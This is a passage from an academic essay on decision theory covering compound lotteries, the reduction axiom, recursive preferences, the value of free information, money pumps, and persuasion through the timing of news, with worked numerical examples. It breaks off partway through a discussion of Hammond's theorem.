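People may misvalue compound lotteries because they find them hard to work out. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) gives some reason to think so, although its experiment used ordinary lotteries. Subjects valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 paid for certain. That mirror is worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Yet people made many of the same odd valuations in both cases, and those who made them for mirrors tended to make them for lotteries too. Oprea suggests that much of what economists attribute to attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something described in parts.

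Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) re-analysed his data in a comment on the paper. They found that 75% of the subjects made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the task. These subjects accounted for most of the similarity between the valuations of lotteries and mirrors. According to the revised abstract of the comment, the subjects who probably understood the task valued mirrors at their expected value but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

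Oprea says in his longer response that his critics refute claims he never made. In his short reply on the blog Data Colada, he points out that prospect theory was always a description of behaviour, which leaves its cause open. He also objected that the critics' results relied on medians, which he thought unstable and unrepresentative. Simonsohn (2025) answered that objection in *"Complexity" 2*.

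The people who understood the task matter more for measuring preferences, and their answers suggest that attitudes to risk remain when confusion is removed. But they were a minority, and if most people misunderstand a payment with no risk, an experimenter should hesitate to infer a preference for stages from the average answer to a two-stage lottery.

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* reports an argument by Loomes that people make more random mistakes when two options have nearly the same value, as a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 do. Such mistakes could lead expected-utility maximisers to show some of Allais's pattern, but probably not all of it. In one pair of questions in the 2010 experiment, 53% chose the gamble over a sure sum, and 88% chose it when the probabilities were scaled down. If everyone who chose the sure sum had really preferred it, and had then picked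 at random in the second question, the share who gambled would have risen only to about 76%.

People may violate other axioms of expected utility more seriously than independence. *Ever since Allais* tested each subject's choices against all the axioms. Most subjects violated independence to a statistically significant degree, but these violations were minor compared with their failures to rank options consistently or to prefer more money to less. Segal's agent drops reduction but is still supposed to rank options consistently and prefer more money to less, so it wouldn't describe these subjects well.

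*Using eye tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* (2025), a preprint, finds that reduction was the predominant strategy, based on people's eye movements and the values they gave to compound lotteries. The order in which people look at a lottery may reveal their method, because folding back starts at the last stage, whereas multiplying probabilities can start at the first. The valuations are better evidence than the eye movements, since people may look at the first stage first just because they read in that order.

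An experimenter could separate mistakes from preferences by using lotteries that are easy to calculate. Most people can work out that two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time. Yet Gul's agent with b = 1 values a 25% chance of winning 100 at 14.3 when a single draw decides it, and at only 11.1 when winning takes two heads in a row. People's aversion to the two tosses was probably a mistake if it disappears when they see "25%" printed beside them, but it looks like a preference if they still pay more for the single draw.

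A compound version of Oprea's mirrors would also help. The experimenter could offer a quarter of 80% of 4,000, paid for certain, and see who values it at 800. If people who do so still value the two-draw gamble below the single draw, the reason is evidently not that they can't multiply. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, subjects mostly coped with simple probabilities, which suggests that complexity causes at least some violations. But many of the French engineers studied by Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido also violated reduction, though engineers can presumably multiply two probabilities.

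### Can an experiment show what is rational?

Even if all subjects treated reduction the same way, that wouldn't show whether a rational agent must accept it. They could all be making a mistake in breaking it, or they might all accept it because they share a taste that reason doesn't require.

Experiments can still test factual claims used in arguments about rationality. For example, defenders of reduction sometimes suggest that nobody who understood the calculation would care about the number of draws. People who understood it and still paid for fewer draws would refute that. They might be irrational anyway, but defenders would need to argue for that on grounds other than confusion. If nearly everyone who paid for fewer draws changed their minds on seeing the final probabilities, it would be hard to present a concern for stages as a considered preference.

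Allais wanted to use experiments for more than this. He wrote of an "experimental definition of rationality", which Mongin (2019) interprets as letting experiments determine which hypotheses about choice are defensible as norms. This requires a way to identify competent subjects that doesn't depend on the axiom in dispute, such as comprehension questions. If the experimenter instead excluded everyone who violates reduction, the results would support reduction by construction.

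Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, proposes judging rules of choice partly by what people do and can do. She counts people's frequent violations of reduction in favour of Segal's approach, although she thinks that abandoning the usual probability calculations makes decision trees awkward to analyse. Her standard is sensible for advice that people have to follow, but much less compelling for an agent that can easily multiply probabilities.

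## When would such an agent pay to avoid free information?

An expected-utility maximiser never loses by looking at free information before it chooses, because it can ignore what it learns. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved the stronger result that such an agent, if it updates by Bayes' rule, does at least as well with the more informative of two sources in every decision problem. Whitmeyer (2024) calls this property *Blackwell monotonicity*. One source is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if adding noise to its signals can produce the other's signals.

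The statistician I. J. Good gave a short argument for the simpler claim in 1967. Suppose signal j arrives with probability P(j), and the agent then takes the action a with the highest expected utility. Then

$$\sum_j P(j)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid j]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_j P(j)\,E[u(a)\mid j]\;=\;\max_a E[u(a)].$$

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing a signal, and the right side is the value of choosing without one. The inequality holds because picking the best action for each signal can't be worse than picking one action for all of them. The equality holds because the conditional expectations average to the overall expectation.

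The second step can fail for a recursive agent. If the agent takes the same action whatever the signal, its final probabilities don't change, but it still goes through an extra stage. It can therefore value ignoring the signal differently from never receiving it.

### Free news in the running example

Suppose a machine makes both draws out of sight. Before choosing between the safe option and the gamble, the agent may look at either draw, both or neither. After choosing, it learns everything else at once. The table compares Gul's agent (b = 1) with an expected-utility maximiser whose utility equals money.

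| What the agent learns before choosing | Gul's agent | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 444.4 | 800 |
| Whether it got through the first draw | 428.6 | 800 |
| Whether the gamble would win | 523.8 | 950 |
| Both | 542.9 | 950 |

With full news, the agent takes the 4,000 whenever the gamble would win and the 3,000 otherwise. This gives it a 20% chance of 4,000, a 5% chance of 3,000 and a 75% chance of nothing, and Gul's condition becomes

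$$0.2(4{,}000-V)+0.05(3{,}000-V)=2\times 0.75\,V,$$

so V is 950/1.75, or 542.9.

Gul's agent would pay up to 15.9 not to see the first draw. Seeing it would cost the agent 63.5, its gradual resolution premium, if it gambled regardless, and switching to the 3,000 recovers only 47.6 of this. Yet the agent would pay up to 98.4 to see both draws. If it already knew whether the gamble would win, it would pay 19.0 to see the first draw as well. So an agent that would pay to avoid a piece of news on its own may still pay to get it along with other news. The first draw is worth nothing to the expected-utility maximiser in either case.

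The sophisticated agent that foresaw its own change of mind would have paid the same 15.9 for a device that forced it to gamble. The recursive agent has no use for that device and instead pays to avoid the news.

### How far does the problem extend?

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) argues that any violation of independence makes an agent refuse free information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers A mixed with some third lottery to B mixed with it. Before choosing between the mixtures, it can find out for free whether it will get the third lottery whatever it chooses. If it looks, it will choose B whenever its choice matters, so looking amounts to choosing the mixture with B. If it doesn't look, it can choose the mixture with A, which it prefers. Wakker assumes only that the agent foresees choosing B, not that it approves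 of that choice in advance.

However, Wakker uses reduction when he equates looking with choosing the mixture with B. His conclusion still holds for an agent that prefers one-shot resolution, because looking is then worth no more than that mixture. But it can fail for an agent that likes gradual resolution. Suppose Gul's agent has b = −½, and the sure 3,000 in the running example is replaced with 3,450. Offered the choice outright, the agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 3,555.6 to it. In a single draw, it prefers a 25% chance of 3,450 (worth 1,380) to a 20% chance of 4,000 (worth 1,333.3), so it violates independence. If it sees the first draw and then gambles, its prospects are worth 1,422.2. This is more than 1,380, so it prefers to see the draw, whereas Wakker's argument predicts that it will refuse.

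Sobel (1989) points out in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* that Wakker's argument also requires one event to settle both mixtures. If each option had its own 25% draw, an agent that looked at both draws before choosing could pick an option whose draw had succeeded. For Gul's agent with b = 1, that would raise the value from 444.4 to 800.

Another way to avoid the problem is to take the past into account. Schlee (1991) notes that Wakker's result depends on separability and that an agent that gives it up need never refuse free information. In the running example, Machina's agent can watch the first draw and still gamble, and its plan is worth 444.4 whether or not it watches.

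Other papers examine how much of Blackwell's ordering still holds. Hilton's *Failure of Blackwell's Theorem under Machina's generalization of expected-utility analysis* (1990) considers Machina's broad family of preferences. Safra and Sulganik's *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations* (1995) shows that for many kinds of additional information, there is an agent who would reject them. Schlee's *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory* (1990) proves that a rank-dependent agent never does worse with perfect information than with none, although imperfect information can leave it worse off.

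Schlee's comparison does not show whether full information is better than partial information. Safra and Sulganik asked whether any agents who fold back but do not maximize expected utility always value perfect information most. Dillenberger answered that, under Segal's conditions, the agents who do so are exactly those who prefer one-shot resolution of uncertainty.

Suppose an agent never prefers a compound lottery to its one-shot version, and it picks its best action after each signal of some partial news. Merging the stages into a single draw can't make it worse off. Replacing its action in each state with the best action for that state raises some prizes and lowers none, so by stochastic dominance this can't hurt either. The result is the lottery it would face with full information, so full information is at least as good for it as the partial news. Conversely, if an agent prefers some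 compound lottery to its one-shot version, we can give it a problem in which its actions make no difference and let the partial news be the first stage of that lottery. It will prefer this partial news to learning everything.

Dillenberger also proves that the agents that prefer gradual resolution are the ones that never prefer no information to some. Gul's agent with a negative b therefore accepts any free information, but it may choose to learn only part of what it could. With a positive b, the agent always chooses full information when it is available, but may prefer no information to partial information.

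### When evidence might mislead

The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends a rank-dependent formula as a theory of rational choice, argued in 2010 that a rational agent averse to the risk of being misled may decline free evidence. Her agent uses the probabilities of the final outcomes to judge the policy of looking at the evidence and then acting, so it still reduces compound lotteries.

Suppose an investor can take 70 for sure or back a firm that pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A free report has a 20% chance of being favourable. The firm's chance of success is 90% after a favourable report and 50% otherwise. Like the rank-dependent agent in the previous examples, the investor squares the probability of doing at least as well as each prize. After a favourable report, backing the firm is worth 81, so the investor backs it. Otherwise, the investor takes the 70.

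Without the report, the investor takes the 70. With it, the investor has an 18% chance of 100 and an 80% chance of 70, but also a 2% chance of ending up with nothing after good news that turned out to be wrong. In a single calculation this policy is worth

$$70\times 0.98^2+30\times 0.18^2=68.2,$$

so the investor would rather not read the report, even though it raises the average payout from 70 to 74.

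If the investor folds back instead, the favourable report counts as a sure 81. Reading it then gives a 20% chance of 81 and an 80% chance of 70, which is worth 70.4, so the investor reads it. A recursive agent therefore doesn't always have Buchak's reason for refusing evidence, because folding back absorbs the 2% chance into a certainty equivalent. Here reduction caused the aversion to information, and dropping reduction removes it. In the running example, however, Gul's agent refuses the same news at the same price whether it folds back or multiplies probabilities and foresees its later choice.

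### Can a trader drain the agent's money?

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it started with less money. An agent that changes its plans is vulnerable to one. Suppose the agent uses Gul's formula with b = 1, multiplies probabilities, and doesn't foresee its own change of mind. It holds a ticket that pays 3,000 only if it gets through the first draw. It will pay 15 to exchange this ticket for one that leads to the gamble. If it gets through the draw, it will pay another 333 to change back, leaving it with the sure 3,000 that its first ticket would have given it, but 348 poorer. If it fails the draw, it loses the 15.

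The recursive agent refuses the first trade, because the gamble after a draw is worth only 381.0 to it. It has one complete and transitive ranking of staged prospects, and each trade it accepts must move it up that ranking. If a series of trades brought it back to its original prospect minus the fees, it would have to prefer less money to more. Dynamic consistency also rules out such a loss when trades are made between the draws, provided the agent knows from the outset what the stages will be.

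With Gul's formula and utility equal to money, the total the agent pays can't exceed the value of its last prospect, before fees, minus the value of its first. A trader who replaces the agent's two-draw gamble with a single draw can charge up to 63.5. To sell the same replacement again, the trader must first pay the agent at least 63.5 to take back the two-draw version.

The limit can still be high. If the 20% chance of 4,000 is split into more and more draws, each equally hard to get through, its value falls towards 160. Dillenberger shows that the fall can be much larger. For a broad class of preferences, any single-stage lottery has a multistage version with the same final probabilities that is worth hardly more than getting the worst prize for sure. An agent facing that version would give up almost all the value of the single draw to have the lottery resolved in one stage instead, although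 it would pay only once.

A critic can also object without describing a cycle. Suppose the agent pays 60 to have its gamble settled in one draw. It then has a 20% chance of gaining 3,940 and an 80% chance of losing 60. Without paying, it would have had the same chances of gaining 4,000 or nothing, so paying leaves it 60 worse off whatever happens.

The agent can reply that it cares about the stages, and the two prospects differ in them, just as a traveller may pay for a direct flight to the same airport. Calling the stages packaging assumes that they shouldn't matter, which is what the reduction axiom says. But a traveller can explain what is bad about changing planes, and the critic is entitled to ask what is bad about a second draw. The agent's preferences are coherent without an answer, but then it is hard to see why anyone would choose to have them or build an agent that had them.

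### Is it absurd to refuse free information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, made a similar objection to theories that treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that people who make those choices will either be sensitive to irrelevant sunk costs or refuse information, and that most economists would think either behaviour absurd or irrational. The sunk-cost complaint applies to agents that take the past into account. Segal's agent ignores the past, so only the complaint about refusing information applies to it.

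A 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* included the criticism and several replies. In one reply, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the existing theories don't show Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He suggests that a rational agent facing unknown odds should look for robust choices rather than try to avoid ambiguity as such. On his account, robust choice depends on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

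Marciano Siniscalchi, who also replied in 2009, explains the refusal of information as a trade-off between information and commitment in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011). His agent has multiple priors and foresees its later choices. It can bet 100 on either of two results, say red and black, after seeing a signal that indicates one of them. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, with a 10% chance that it indicates red and the result is black, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The agent doesn't know how the 80% divides between red and black.

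The agent would win 80% of the time if it followed the signal. But once it sees "red", it considers the possibility that all the correct signals are black. A red signal would then always be wrong, so the worst-case chance of red is zero, while the worst-case chance of black is 11%. The agent therefore bets against the signal, and does the same if the signal is black, so it wins only 20% of the time. That is still better than its worst-case chance of 10% without the signal. The signal is therefore worth 70 to the agent if it can commit to following it and 10 if it can't. In other problems, the loss of commitment can outweigh the benefit of the signal, and the agent may then reasonably pay not to see it.

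This explains well why a sophisticated agent refuses information, although the example reflects poorly on how the agent revises its beliefs. The explanation doesn't apply to a recursive agent, because such an agent has no conflict with its later self.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the charge rests on a miscalculation of the value of information. In his example, an investor believes a new drug has exactly a one-third chance of performing regularly, but has no idea whether it is otherwise more likely to perform well or badly. Before she invests, she can learn whether it performs badly. The usual argument evaluates both learning and declining with the beliefs she holds if she declines. Hill replies that choosing to learn can change what she expects to find out, and therefore her current beliefs, if these are to fit the beliefs she expects to hold later.

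He proves that a dynamically consistent agent with multiple priors never refuses information if the set of probabilities it considers after choosing to learn lies within the set it considers after declining. Suppose the investor already expects to hear whether the drug performs regularly. She is always willing to accept news about a bad performance in addition to that, but she may decline it as a replacement, because she would have to give up the information she already expected, so the news isn't really free. Critics may still find it odd that agreeing to receive a report changes her view of the drug before she has read it.

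Hill's defence concerns unknown odds. In the running example, the agent knows all the odds, and looking at the first draw doesn't deprive it of any other news. It therefore can't justify its refusal by the loss of other news, and has to defend its dislike of the extra stage itself.

People sometimes refuse information because they would rather not know it. In a comment published alongside Sobel's, David Kelsey imagines someone who may carry a gene that would kill them at around 40. They decline a test because they don't want to spend the years before then knowing they will die, even if the result wouldn't change what they could do. Wakker replied that they should be indifferent to the test if the result really affected neither their actions nor their utilities, and he suspected that Kelsey's example had changed the utilities.

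Segal's agent would agree with Wakker here. A test that gives a definite answer resolves all the uncertainty in one stage, and by time neutrality the agent doesn't mind whether that happens now or at 40. With b = 1, the agent would refuse only a test that left some doubt, such as one that moved the probability from 50% to either 25% or 75%. It can't be refusing out of dread of bad news, since it would accept a definite test, which could give it the worst possible news.

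## Can whoever controls the timing of news steer such an agent?

Gul's agent would pay up to 15.9 not to see the first draw, so anyone who decides whether it sees that draw has some power over it. Suppose a casino runs both draws. The casino can't change the odds or the prizes, but it can either announce the first draw before the agent chooses between the 3,000 and the gamble, or say nothing until the end. The agent knows in advance which the casino will do.

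If the casino says nothing, the agent gambles and values its prospects at 444.4. If the casino announces the first draw, the same gamble is worth 381.0 to the agent, so it takes the 3,000 and values its prospects at 428.6. The gamble pays 800 on average and the 3,000 option pays 750, so a casino that pays the prizes saves an average of 50 by making the announcement. A casino that earned a commission on gambles would keep quiet. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the same option either way.

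The casino can take much more by breaking its word, because dynamic consistency protects the recursive agent only at stages it expects. If the casino promises not to announce the result of the first draw, the agent will pay 15 to exchange a ticket for the 3,000 for a ticket for the gamble. If the casino then announces that the agent has got through the first draw, the agent will pay 333 to change back. The agent loses 348 in total, the same as the agent that changes its plans.

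The casino can also add stages, and enough of them can make a lottery worth little more to the agent than its worst prize. Dillenberger proves this with coin tosses. In a simple version of his construction, the agent wins 100 if most of an odd number of fair coins land heads, so its chance of winning is 50% however many coins are tossed. If it watches every toss, Gul's agent with b = 1 values the lottery as if each coin had only a one-in-three chance of landing heads. The lottery is then worth 33.3 with one toss, 25.9 with three, 21.0 with five and 5.6 with twenty-one.

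### The same auction in different steps

In a descending-price auction, the price falls until someone stops it and buys. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits a price and the highest bidder pays their own bid. The two are equivalent under expected utility. In both, a bidder has to pick one price. While the price falls, they learn only that nobody has bought yet, and their choice matters only in that case. Robert Weber argued in 1982 that bidders who make Allais's choices may treat the two auctions differently, and Karni and Safra later studied auctions in which bidders violate independence.

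A seller can steer the agent in the running example by choosing the type of auction. Suppose an object is worth 10,000 to the agent, which can bid 7,000 with a 25% chance of winning or 6,000 with a 20% chance. In a sealed-bid auction, it prefers a 20% chance of gaining 4,000 to a 25% chance of gaining 3,000, so it bids 6,000. In a descending-price auction, if the price falls to 7,000, the agent can gain 3,000 for sure or wait for an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. It prefers the sure gain, so it buys at 7,000. If rivals bid the same way in both auctions, the seller never does worse with the descending-price auction and sometimes gets 1,000 more.

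The sophisticated agent multiplies probabilities but also buys at 7,000, because it ignores past risks, so the seller doesn't need a bidder who rejects reduction. Machina's agent waits for 6,000 in both auctions. A price difference between the two formats would therefore suggest that bidders violate independence and have separable preferences, but it wouldn't show that they fold back. The evidence doesn't clearly support even the first conclusion, because laboratory auctions in the early 1980s tended to produce lower prices in the descending format, the opposite of what this example predicts.

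### How often should a fund report?

A fund manager controls the timing of news by deciding how often to send statements. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found in 1997 that students invested less in risky assets when they saw their results more often. Michael Haigh and John List found an even stronger effect among professional traders in 2005. In both experiments, however, people who saw their results more often could also change their investments more often.

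Charles Bellemare and colleagues removed this difference in 2005. As Dillenberger describes the experiment, every subject committed in advance to investing the same amount in each of three periods. One group heard the result after every draw and the other heard only the final total. The first group invested significantly less, although its members could not act on the extra news. This is the cleanest evidence of the three that feedback itself has an effect, but the 2026 paper that attributes the effect to decision flexibility disputes this interpretation.

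A recursive agent can behave like Bellemare's subjects. Suppose it must decide whether to make three bets, each of which wins 250 with probability one third and otherwise loses 100. With b = 0.4, if the agent will watch each round, each is worth −7.9, so the three are worth −23.7 and it refuses. If it will hear only the total, the three are worth 12.9 and it accepts. It makes the same two decisions for any b between 0.25 and about 0.56. With b = 1, it refuses in both cases.

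A fund that wants this agent's money should therefore send fewer statements. Receiving fewer statements also makes the agent better off by its own ranking, unlike hearing the casino's announcement.

### What if the audience enjoys the wait?

*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) studies an audience that enjoys news as entertainment. A designer chooses how to reveal information over time, and the audience updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A period has more suspense when the next period's beliefs have greater variance, and more surprise when the current belief is further from the previous one.

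Suppose a novelist has four chapters in which to reveal whether the accused is guilty, and the reader starts at 50%. If the reader ends up certain, the variances of the changes in belief add up to 0.25 on average, however the novelist divides the news between chapters. If the reader enjoys variance but each extra unit adds less enjoyment, the novelist should spread it evenly, with 0.0625 in each chapter. The first chapter then moves the reader's belief in guilt to either 25% or 75%, and each later chapter either strengthens the reader's current view or reverses it.

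| Chapter | Belief in the likelier verdict at the start | Chance of a reversal | Change in belief if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75.0% | 14.6% | 60 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 9.2% | 79 points |
| 4 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93 points |

Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015) quotes a passage from the article that describes the same pattern, with plot twists becoming "less likely but more dramatic" as the book goes on. According to the passage, most existing sports rules can't maximize suspense. A novelist writing for Gul's agent with b = 1 would do best to reveal the verdict in a single sentence.

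### What should a well-meaning adviser say?

*Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) considers a listener who, unlike the audience for a novel, has to act, and whose well-being also depends directly on what they believe. An adviser who wants the best for this listener commits in advance to a message for every possible state of the world.

The adviser should reveal everything if the listener's utility after choosing the best action is a convex function of their belief, and nothing if it is concave. For example, suppose the listener has to guess whether a number is 0 or 1, pays a penalty equal to the squared error, and gains k times the variance of their belief. If they think the number is 1 with probability ν, their best guess is ν, which gives them an expected utility of (k − 1)ν(1 − ν). When k is between 0 and 1, the listener dislikes information for its own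 sake but should still hear everything, because the benefit of a better guess outweighs that dislike. When k is above 1, the dislike outweighs the benefit, so they should hear nothing.

Lipnowski and Mathevet note that this is the same test of curvature that decided whether Kreps and Porteus's agent wanted early news. Many listeners fit neither case. For instance, they may want to hear good news but not bad news. Telling them only the good news doesn't work, because they will take silence as bad news. In one medical example, the doctor should tell only healthy patients that they need no treatment, but should sometimes recommend aggressive treatment to healthy patients too. Patients told they need no treatment then know they are well, while those told to take treatment can still hope they are.

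If a listener dislikes information for its own sake, the adviser loses nothing by only recommending an action. In the published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) also find that someone who suffers from temptation shouldn't know what they are missing.

The result about recommendations doesn't carry over to Segal's agent. Suppose an adviser sees both draws in the running example. The adviser recommends the 3,000 if the agent got through the first draw and the gamble would lose, and otherwise recommends the gamble. The agent follows this advice and values it at 535.4, but would value full news at 542.9. When the adviser recommends gambling, the agent still doesn't know whether it got through, so some risk remains for the second stage. Lipnowski and Mathevet's listener takes a plain average over the beliefs the adviser might produce, whereas Segal's agent is also averse to disappointment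 about which belief it ends up with.

### Can vague messages mislead a consistent agent?

So far, the agent has known what each message means. In 2019, Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li modelled a sender who can obscure the meaning. The sender might use two messages whose meanings are swapped between two codes, without telling the receiver which code is in use. An ambiguity-averse receiver fears the worse meaning of whichever message arrives, so the sender can push them towards a safe action.

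*Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) objects that this relies on dynamic inconsistency. In its example, the receiver chooses between the status quo and a new option, and would choose the new option with no message. The sender can get an inconsistent receiver to choose the status quo after every message. But before any message arrives, the worst case from always choosing the new option is better than the worst case from always choosing the status quo, whatever messages the sender uses. So a receiver who sticks to their original ranking won't choose the status quo after every message.

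*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) shows that vagueness can still help the sender. In its example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, hoping to guide an investor between two useful investments and away from a speculative one. The test is either fully informative or useless. If the investor knows the odds, the regulator can use the informative test at most 75% of the time, because otherwise bad news will drive the investor to speculate. The regulator and the investor then each get an average payoff of 1.25.

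If the odds are ambiguous and the investor values each average payoff x at ln(x + 5), the regulator can raise the weight on the informative test to 78%. The informative test gives the investor 1.5 and the useless one gives 0.5. When choosing an action, the investor multiplies each test's weight by the slope of ln(x + 5) at that test's payoff, which gives 0.78/6.5 = 0.12 and 0.22/5.5 = 0.04. The investor therefore acts as if the informative test had three quarters of the weight, and still avoids speculation. The average payoff rises to 1.28 for both the regulator and the investor, and the investor prefers this to 1.25 even after allowing for ambiguity.

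This works because both parties prefer the informative test. Cheng and colleagues prove that the sender can gain from ambiguity only if some test the receiver would obey without ambiguity can be split into two tests that both parties rank the same way. The sender never gains this way if the receiver has only two actions. A consistent receiver never does worse than with no messages, while an inconsistent one may do better by opting out in advance.

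Segal's agent is also dynamically consistent but lacks that guarantee, since the casino's announcement left it worse off than silence would have. Cheng and colleagues' receiver picks the best plan at the outset, and one available plan is to ignore every message, which is worth the same as hearing none. Segal's agent has no equivalent plan, because a message adds a stage to the lottery even if the agent ignores its content.

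### Steering through mistakes and through fear of bad outcomes

Timing can also matter because people update their beliefs badly. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) asks when a sender gains or loses by splitting information into steps if the receiver acts only at the end. Within a broad class of updating rules, the sender is indifferent to splitting in every problem if and only if the rule is *divisible*. A rule is divisible if the receiver ends up with the same belief whether signals arrive together or in sequence, as happens under Bayes' rule.

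Suppose a judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, and she starts at 30%. The prosecutor designs the investigation to maximize convictions. A Bayesian judge convicts 60% of the time. A judge who neglects base rates, taking the square root of her prior odds whenever she updates, convicts 75.8% of the time. If the prosecutor first gives this judge an uninformative report, her belief moves towards even odds before the real evidence arrives, and she convicts 86.6% of the time. The prosecutor gets these extra convictions by changing what the judge believes, whereas the casino changed the agent's beliefs about the odds only by telling it the truth.

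*Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) studies a receiver who updates correctly but judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose she averages over the worst half, and there are two equally likely signals. After the first, going ahead pays 5 for certain. After the second, it pays 10 with a 75% chance and nothing otherwise, so its worst half also averages 5. Declining pays 4.5, so she goes ahead after either signal. If the sender merges the signals into a single recommendation to go ahead, the worst half averages only 3.75 and she declines.

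The sender must therefore reveal more than the recommended action. Chen shows that it is enough to also reveal which of the finitely many linear pieces of the receiver's formula applies. The sender can then find the best policy with a linear program of manageable size.

*Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) considers a sender who uses information to shift a receiver's unstable attitude to risk. The casino doesn't need an unstable preference to steer the agent. The agent uses the same formula with the same b throughout, although an observer might think the casino's announcement had made the agent more cautious.

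### What can the agent do about it?

The agent's simplest defence is to refuse interim reports. This restores the 444.4, but the agent has to refuse all of them, because if the casino reports only success, the agent can infer failure from silence. It also has to choose before the first draw, because if the casino asks for a choice only when the agent has got through, the agent learns that it got through from being asked.

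Committing in advance doesn't help on its own, because an agent that has committed to gamble but still watches the first draw has prospects worth only 381.0. Likewise, the recursive bidder in the descending-price auction gains from placing an order to buy at 6,000 only if it also leaves the room.

The agent can combine the two by telling a broker to gamble and to report only the final result. Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest something similar for families. A paediatrician can tell the parents as much as suits them and let them decide how much to tell the child. In their model, the child's greater dislike of information is enough to guarantee that this works if there are two possible states, such as healthy and ill, but not if there are more. A broker, however, would control the timing of the news, and one who wanted to influence the agent could do everything the casino could.

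The agent can still lose money if the casino can charge for any of these defences. The casino can threaten to announce the first draw and charge up to 15.9 to stay silent, or up to 63.5 if the agent is already committed to the gamble. The agent can limit the damage by agreeing on a schedule of reports before it buys anything, and by assuming that the casino will make an announcement whenever it gains from doing so. An agent that expected the announcement would never have paid 15 to change its ticket.

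### Is it manipulation?

If the agent cares about stages, a novelist who prolongs the suspense or a doctor who withholds a partial result gives the agent what it wants. If that were manipulation, respecting any preference about news would be manipulative too. The casino that announces the first draw to save money is harder to defend. It tells no lies and the agent knows all the odds, but it picks the schedule the agent likes less because that schedule changes the agent's choice.

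Sellers exploit preferences all the time, but the casino's announcement looks more like manipulation than raising the price of umbrellas in the rain does. Rain gives people a reason to want an umbrella, whereas the casino creates the stage that makes the gamble unattractive. A reasonable test is whether the agent would have chosen the schedule if offered the alternative at the same price. It would have chosen the fund's infrequent statements but not the casino's announcement. A secret change of schedule is clearly a breach of trust, whatever one thinks of the other cases.

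The test assumes that the agent's concern for stages is a preference. If it is a mistake, the fund is profiting from confusion, much as the prosecutor exploits the judge who neglects base rates, and the agent's own ranking no longer shows what is good for it. The fund can't tell a preference from a mistake by looking only at the agent's investments. To find out, it could show the agent the final probabilities for both schedules side by side and ask again which it prefers.

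Disclosure rules face a similar problem. Requiring an adviser to reveal everything at once would suit Gul's agent, which always does best with full information. But if the adviser had to pass on each piece of information as it arrived, the news would come in more stages, which could leave the agent worse off than hearing nothing until the end.

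## Does giving up reduction answer Hammond's argument for expected utility?

If caring about stages is a mistake, some principle of rational choice should rule it out. Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem seems to provide one, because it derives the independence axiom from three premises about how an agent behaves in decision trees.

### The theorem

Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the premises. In plain terms they are:

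- The agent has some acceptable behaviour in every finite tree that one could build from a given set of outcomes, using choices and draws with known, positive probabilities.
- At each choice, the agent does what it would do if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem.
- Each tree makes certain lotteries over outcomes available, and the agent's behaviour amounts to choosing the most desirable of them. Two trees that make the same lotteries available must therefore lead to the same lotteries.

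The agent therefore has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If its behaviour also responds continuously to changes in the probabilities, it maximises expected utility.

The running example shows how independence follows. Suppose the agent takes 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 when that is the whole problem. By the second premise, it also takes the 3,000 if it reaches that choice after the first draw. In the tree, it then gets a 25% chance of 3,000 when it could have had a 20% chance of 4,000. A direct choice between those two chances, each settled in one draw, offers the same lotteries. By the third premise, the agent must take the 25% chance of 3,000 there too, so it can't make Allais's choices. The same argument works for any two lotteries and any first draw.

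Hammond calls the second premise dynamic consistency, but it is closer to what most of the literature on Allais's choices calls separability. His premises don't mention plans. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond says that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent but that this is irrelevant, because only the move the agent actually makes at each choice counts.

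The recursive agent takes the 3,000 in the tree and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the single draw. So do the agent that changes its plan and the sophisticated agent that foresees the change. All three break the third premise in the same way. Only the recursive agent had planned to take the 3,000 all along, but that makes no difference to the theorem. To answer Hammond, a defender of recursive preferences has to explain why the third premise is wrong.

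### Where Hammond multiplies the probabilities

Reduction isn't on Hammond's list of premises, because he builds it into the definition of what a tree makes available. In the 2022 paper, if a draw leads to lottery λ with probability α and to lottery μ otherwise, the result gives each prize y the probability

$$\alpha\,\lambda(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu(y).$$

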